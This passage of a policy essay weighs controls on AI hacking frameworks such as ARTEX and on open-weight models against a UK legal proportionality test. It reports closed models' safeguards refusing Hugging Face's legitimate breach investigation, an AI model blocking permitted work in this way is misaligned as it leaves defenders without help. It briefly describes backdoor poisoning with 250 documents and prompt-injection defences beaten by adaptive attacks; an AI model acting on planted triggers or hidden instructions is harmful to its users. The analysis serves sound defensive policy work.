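To decide whether a measure is proportionate, British courts ask four questions, which the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) repeats from an earlier case. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right? Is the measure rationally connected to that aim? Could the government have used a less intrusive measure? Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests? Under the third question, an alternative counts only if it would not "unacceptably" compromise the aim, the wording adopted in *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*. A weaker control can therefore be the right one if it gives up only a little protection.

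In the earlier case, from 2013, the Treasury had ordered financial institutions not to deal with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. The court struck the order down after "an exacting analysis of the factual evidence", in the words of a judge quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013). The majority found it arbitrary to single out one bank when others posed the same risk. An order against ARTEX alone would have a similar weakness, because PentAGI, Cairn and other frameworks do much the same work.

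In *Shvidler* the majority gave ministers wider latitude and upheld a worldwide freeze that the government had imposed on a businessman's assets after Russia invaded Ukraine. Lord Leggatt dissented because he found the government's case too weak to show that the freeze served its aim at all. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) calls parts of the dissent unfair, since the majority did make its own assessment. But Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality* notes that the majority also accepted less direct measures when the aim is vital to the national interest.

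Almost any control on hacking tools could satisfy the second question on those terms. A government that wants its controls to be good as well as lawful should therefore apply the test more strictly than a court would. It can do this even if its own courts use a different test.

### The evidence each question needs

A control's aim has to be specific enough to show whether the control has failed. "Making AI secure" is too vague, but a government can count successful break-ins at hospitals and water utilities and aim to reduce them. The cases so far justify an aim like that. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, lists healthcare, telecommunications, defence and government among the sectors that the FBI says ARTEX users have targeted.

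Showing that a control has a real effect is much harder, because it takes counts of successful attacks from before and after the control, including attacks by people who switched tools. Nobody has published such counts for an agent framework. The campaign against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike comes closest, but its counts were of copies of the tool rather than break-ins.

To answer the third question, a government should compare a control with what the same money or effort would achieve elsewhere. One alternative is to fix the familiar mistakes that attackers exploit. In *ARTEX Didn’t Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period*, from the digital rights group SMEX, Ghandour (2026) argues that this is the best defence because ARTEX exploits those mistakes faster and more cheaply. If a grant for small utilities would prevent as many break-ins as a publication limit for the same money or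 effort, the limit fails this test.

Weighing benefits against harms requires data on lawful users, which is scarce. For example, ThreatBook counted the networks where people ran CyberStrikeAI, but not the flaws they found there. Lord Leggatt also reasonably objected that "fair balance" assumes a common unit for measuring public benefits and private wrongs. The added-harm formula can include the cost of a break-in, but it doesn't put a price on a patient's privacy or a researcher's freedom to publish. Officials have to judge openly how much these matter instead of hiding that judgement in a total.

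### The case for openness

In 2024, CISA's *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons* described a general consensus among security specialists, after decades of debate, that free dual-use tools help defenders more than they help attackers. Many attackers will get the tools whether or not anyone publishes them, so restricting them mostly deprives defenders.

That consensus predates ARTEX by about two years. It was based on tools that needed a skilled operator, so the shortage of skilled criminals limited the damage. CISA's December 2026 bulletin found no new techniques, but the added speed and scale could shift the balance, though nobody has measured by how much.

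The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues in *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* that flaws in closed systems can stay hidden for longer because fewer people work on those systems, and that openness lets poorly funded institutions take part. It also concedes that open projects often have nobody responsible for dealing with misuse, a serious problem with the ARTEX forks. The institute is interested in "hybrid" arrangements, such as giving some users more access than others. In a separate roadmap, it calls on the US government to treat open-source AI as a national security priority and publish voluntary guidelines for deploying it safely.

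R Street Institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* cites a World Economic Forum estimate that the world needs more than four million additional security professionals. Agents could do some of that work, so using them for defense may be very valuable.

In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the safeguards got in the way because the model companies could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. The company's agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

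A programme for verified defenders might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send attack data to an outside company. The case is more direct evidence for open weights than for open frameworks, though, because Hugging Face could probably have written the software to run its analysis agents itself.

Openness also has political value, because someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with a company that a government could pressure. In December 2026, Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* exaggerated when it called open-weight models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, since activists managed without them for a long time.

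### The case for restriction

The best argument for restricting publication is that nobody can take back a dangerous model once a developer has published it, whereas if a government holds back a harmless one for three months, users lose only those three months. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warns that, without substantial progress on standards for openness, each new open-weight release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with a rigorous risk assessment to determine how open each model should be.

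In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy answers the usual objection, that criminals would download them anyway, by arguing that governments ban many things some people still obtain and that a ban can work without being perfect. People get large models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and the law can reach both. MacCarthy concedes that the law cannot easily reach offshore services, and so wants the US to seek China's cooperation, using access to the American market as leverage.

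This answer works well for large models but less well for frameworks, which are small programs that run on ordinary computers and are easy to share. If people could only get them illicitly, that would deter a hospital's IT department much more than a criminal.

Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published in July 2026, falls between these two positions. It opposes a ban but calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic also doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, but protecting people from it would take years. The example applies less well to computer security, where a software maker can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Anthropic is right that testing should decide the matter case by case.

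Anthropic sells closed models, so a rule that burdens open ones could help its business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, fear regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI has much the same commercial interest, yet it signed the industry letter against restricting open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A company's commercial interest is a reason to check its argument, but it doesn't reliably predict the company's position or prove the argument wrong. Exempting less capable models, as Anthropic suggests, would also protect many small developers.

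### Standards for organisations that use agents

Two think tanks with different politics want the government to promote security standards. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, written for the Center for a New American Security, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) argue that risk depends on the deployment as well as the model. Two agents with the same model can pose very different risks if one reads only trusted files and the other browses the web and sends email. A sensible standard would therefore cover what an agent can read and change, whether someone can undo its actions, and who sees the logs.

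Hayum and colleagues also warn against approval steps that only look like oversight. A person who approves three of an agent's 50 actions hasn't supervised the other 47. They recommend a shared vocabulary for suspicious agent behaviour and suggest that companies voluntarily keep basic activity records for a minimum period, such as 30 days. These records would help investigators, but some business customers pay for services that keep no data, often for good reasons. Limiting the records to technical details, as Hayum and colleagues propose, would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

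The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, treats security mainly as a way to speed up adoption of agents. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (May 2026), Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood argued that legitimate security concerns are slowing federal agencies' use of agents. They want standards for developing and deploying agents, along with research into reliability. One of their concerns is poisoned training data. Researchers planted a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters using only 250 malicious documents, so an agency can't assume that a model is safe just because it runs on the agency's own server.

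Standards such as deployment guides are inexpensive and restrict very little, but they only influence organisations that want to be safe, not criminals.

### Six options compared

The table applies the last three questions to six options, since all six options can have the same legitimate aim. The judgements are for late 2026 and would change with better evidence.

| Option | Likely effect on harm | Less restrictive alternative | Main cost | Judgement |
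|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new control | None beyond existing law and voluntary action | None | Avoidable break-ins continue | Too little |
| Standards and monitoring | Moderate where organisations comply, small against attackers | Advice without monitoring | Administrative work and some privacy | Justified |
| Limits on official use | Large for government data, none elsewhere | Limits for sensitive data only | Lost time savings | Justified for sensitive systems |
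| Duties on model companies | Moderate against attackers who rent a model | Voluntary safeguards | Refusals of lawful work, higher costs | Justified for the most capable models and the firms that host them |
| Limits on publishing offensive frameworks | Very small once copies exist, possibly useful before | A short voluntary delay | Fewer free tools for testers, limits on speech | Voluntary delay justified, legal limit not yet |
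| Ban on open frameworks generally | Very small | All of the others | Most ordinary uses of free agents | Not justified |

Modest controls adopted early may prevent a legislature from imposing excessive ones after a serious breach. Hayum and colleagues expect that, without good security practices, adoption will either stall or continue until such a breach forces a disruptive correction. A legislature that acts the week after a breach shuts down a hospital will probably choose broader controls than it needs.

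Whether to impose duties on model companies is harder to decide. Voluntary safeguards are less restrictive, but attackers can go to whichever company has the fewest, and a common duty would reduce that problem. To limit the burden, the law should cover only the most capable models and require companies to offer verified defenders a way past refusals. It could also reward compliance through a safe harbour, which usually protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. In October 2026, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed a safe harbour for open weights. One condition could be testing a model inside offensive frameworks before release.

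A general ban on open frameworks would be ineffective and very harmful. People already have copies, and someone with a strong model can have it write much of a new framework. Small companies also rely on free frameworks to turn models into something useful. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that the seller of a closed model will build only so many harnesses, whereas anyone can build one for an open-weight model. A ban on open frameworks would lose much of that advantage. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asked whether a government could even implement a ban on open weights, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. Both questions are at least as difficult for frameworks.

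### A general-purpose assistant in a health ministry

Suppose a health ministry is considering OpenClaw for 1,000 office staff. The figures here are invented. The agent would save each person two hours a week, worth $30 an hour, so the ministry would gain $2.88 million over 48 working weeks. But each year there is a 10% chance that the agent leaks patient records, which would cost $10 million, so the average loss is $1 million a year.

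A full ban would avoid $1 million in expected leak losses but lose $2.88 million in time savings. If the ministry instead keeps the agent away from patient records, it loses a quarter of the time savings, or $720,000. The chance of a leak falls to 2%, which reduces expected losses by $800,000. The net benefit of this narrower limit is only $80,000, but that figure excludes the patients' interest in privacy, which makes the case for the limit much stronger.

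Going from the narrow limit to a full ban removes the last 2% of the risk and costs another $2.16 million, so it makes financial sense only if a leak would cost more than $108 million. A leak at an intelligence agency could plausibly cost that much, so a full ban may be proportionate there even though it isn't at the health ministry.

Nothing in this case supports a limit on publishing OpenClaw. The ministry already controls what it installs, and a limit would take the program away from everyone else without making patient records safer.

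### An offensive framework before and after publication

CISA's 2024 article distinguishes harms that the person running a model wants from those the person is trying to avoid. The health ministry doesn't want a leak, so it will follow good rules on use. Rules on using ARTEX would restrain only honest testers, because someone attacking a hospital with it wants to get in. A control on an offensive framework therefore has to work through somebody other than the attacker.

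Restricting ARTEX's publisher is no longer useful. Cox spoke to multiple people who were still distributing the framework in November, after its author had withdrawn it, so a publication limit now would fail the second question. Requiring firms that rent out DeepSeek and similar models to investigate signs of an attack has a better chance of working, because it would reach operators who don't run the models themselves. It would also leave the code available to testers, though some would have to prove they had permission. Better defences would protect against many of the attackers this requirement misses.

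Delaying publication may be worthwhile for a framework that nobody has released yet. Suppose a university team builds one that breaks into three times as many systems as any free framework running the same model, and no copies exist outside the team. A three-month delay could do some good, particularly if the team uses the time to report the flaws it found and let defenders try the framework. Testers would lose little, since they never had it. But if the new framework is no better than the existing ones, a delay protects almost nobody and the team might as well publish.

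A legal requirement to delay would be harder to justify. An anonymous developer abroad could ignore it, and in the United States it could conflict with the protection of code as speech. Universities, research funders and security conferences could make the delay a condition of their support. This would mainly affect careful developers, but one of them may well make a large advance.

### Errors that distort the comparison

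The benefit of banning a framework is the harm the ban would prevent, but people often count all the harm from the framework's misuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers use a framework in 40 break-ins a year, each costing $500,000, for a total of $20 million. If 80% of these break-ins would happen even with a ban, because attackers kept a copy or switched tools, the ban would prevent only eight a year, saving $4 million.

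Leaving out defensive use makes the error worse. If lawful testing with the same framework prevents 12 break-ins a year, and half of the testers can't afford a substitute, the ban causes about six break-ins, at a cost of $3 million. The ban's net benefit is then $1 million, one-twentieth of the original figure. If 90% of the attackers' break-ins would happen anyway, the ban does more harm than good. Supporters of openness can make the opposite mistake by counting every download as defensive use.

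Another common error is to judge a release by its developers' intentions, which matter in a criminal trial but are a poor guide to what the release will do. Cox reports that ARTEX's author called the attacks "entirely counter to my original intent". CyberStrikeAI's page had instructions to use the program only on systems people owned or had permission to test, but The Hacker News notes that this did little to stop attackers.

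A control should be judged by the attacks it prevents rather than by its intended targets. For example, the first American draft of the Wassenaar rule was aimed at spyware sales, but it would have burdened researchers reporting flaws.

### Events that should change the controls

A government should decide in advance which events would change its mind about its controls, because it will be under pressure after a serious attack. These events should be specific enough for outsiders to check whether they have happened.

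| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model breaks into the Zero Energy test network in most attempts | Tighten: require tests inside offensive frameworks before similar models come out, and speed up help for small utilities |
| Investigators confirm that someone without hacking experience used a free framework to interrupt an essential service | Tighten: extend duties on firms that rent out models and servers |
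| A controlled trial finds that a new framework greatly improves beginners' results compared with existing tools | Tighten: consider a compulsory delay for similar frameworks |
| Successful break-ins don't fall within a year of a new control, and attackers have switched tools | Relax: end that control |
| Verified defenders still face frequent refusals | Relax: reduce the checks or widen access |
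| Agents resist hidden instructions in repeated independent tests | Relax: allow official use with more sensitive data |

The first event could come as early as the first half of 2027 if open-weight models keep up their recent pace.

Testers who check whether an agent resists hidden instructions must be free to change their methods. Hayum and colleagues cite research on 12 defences that were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. An agency that relaxed its limits because of the original results would have made a bad mistake.

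A rise in the number of exposed consoles should not be a trigger, because a scan can't tell attackers from testers.

Every control should also have an expiry date. Britain's 2018 sanctions law required ministers to review each set of regulations every year and each asset freeze every three years, but Parliament has since repealed both duties, as the judgment in *Shvidler* records. If a control instead ends automatically after two years, its supporters have to show that it worked before a legislature renews it.
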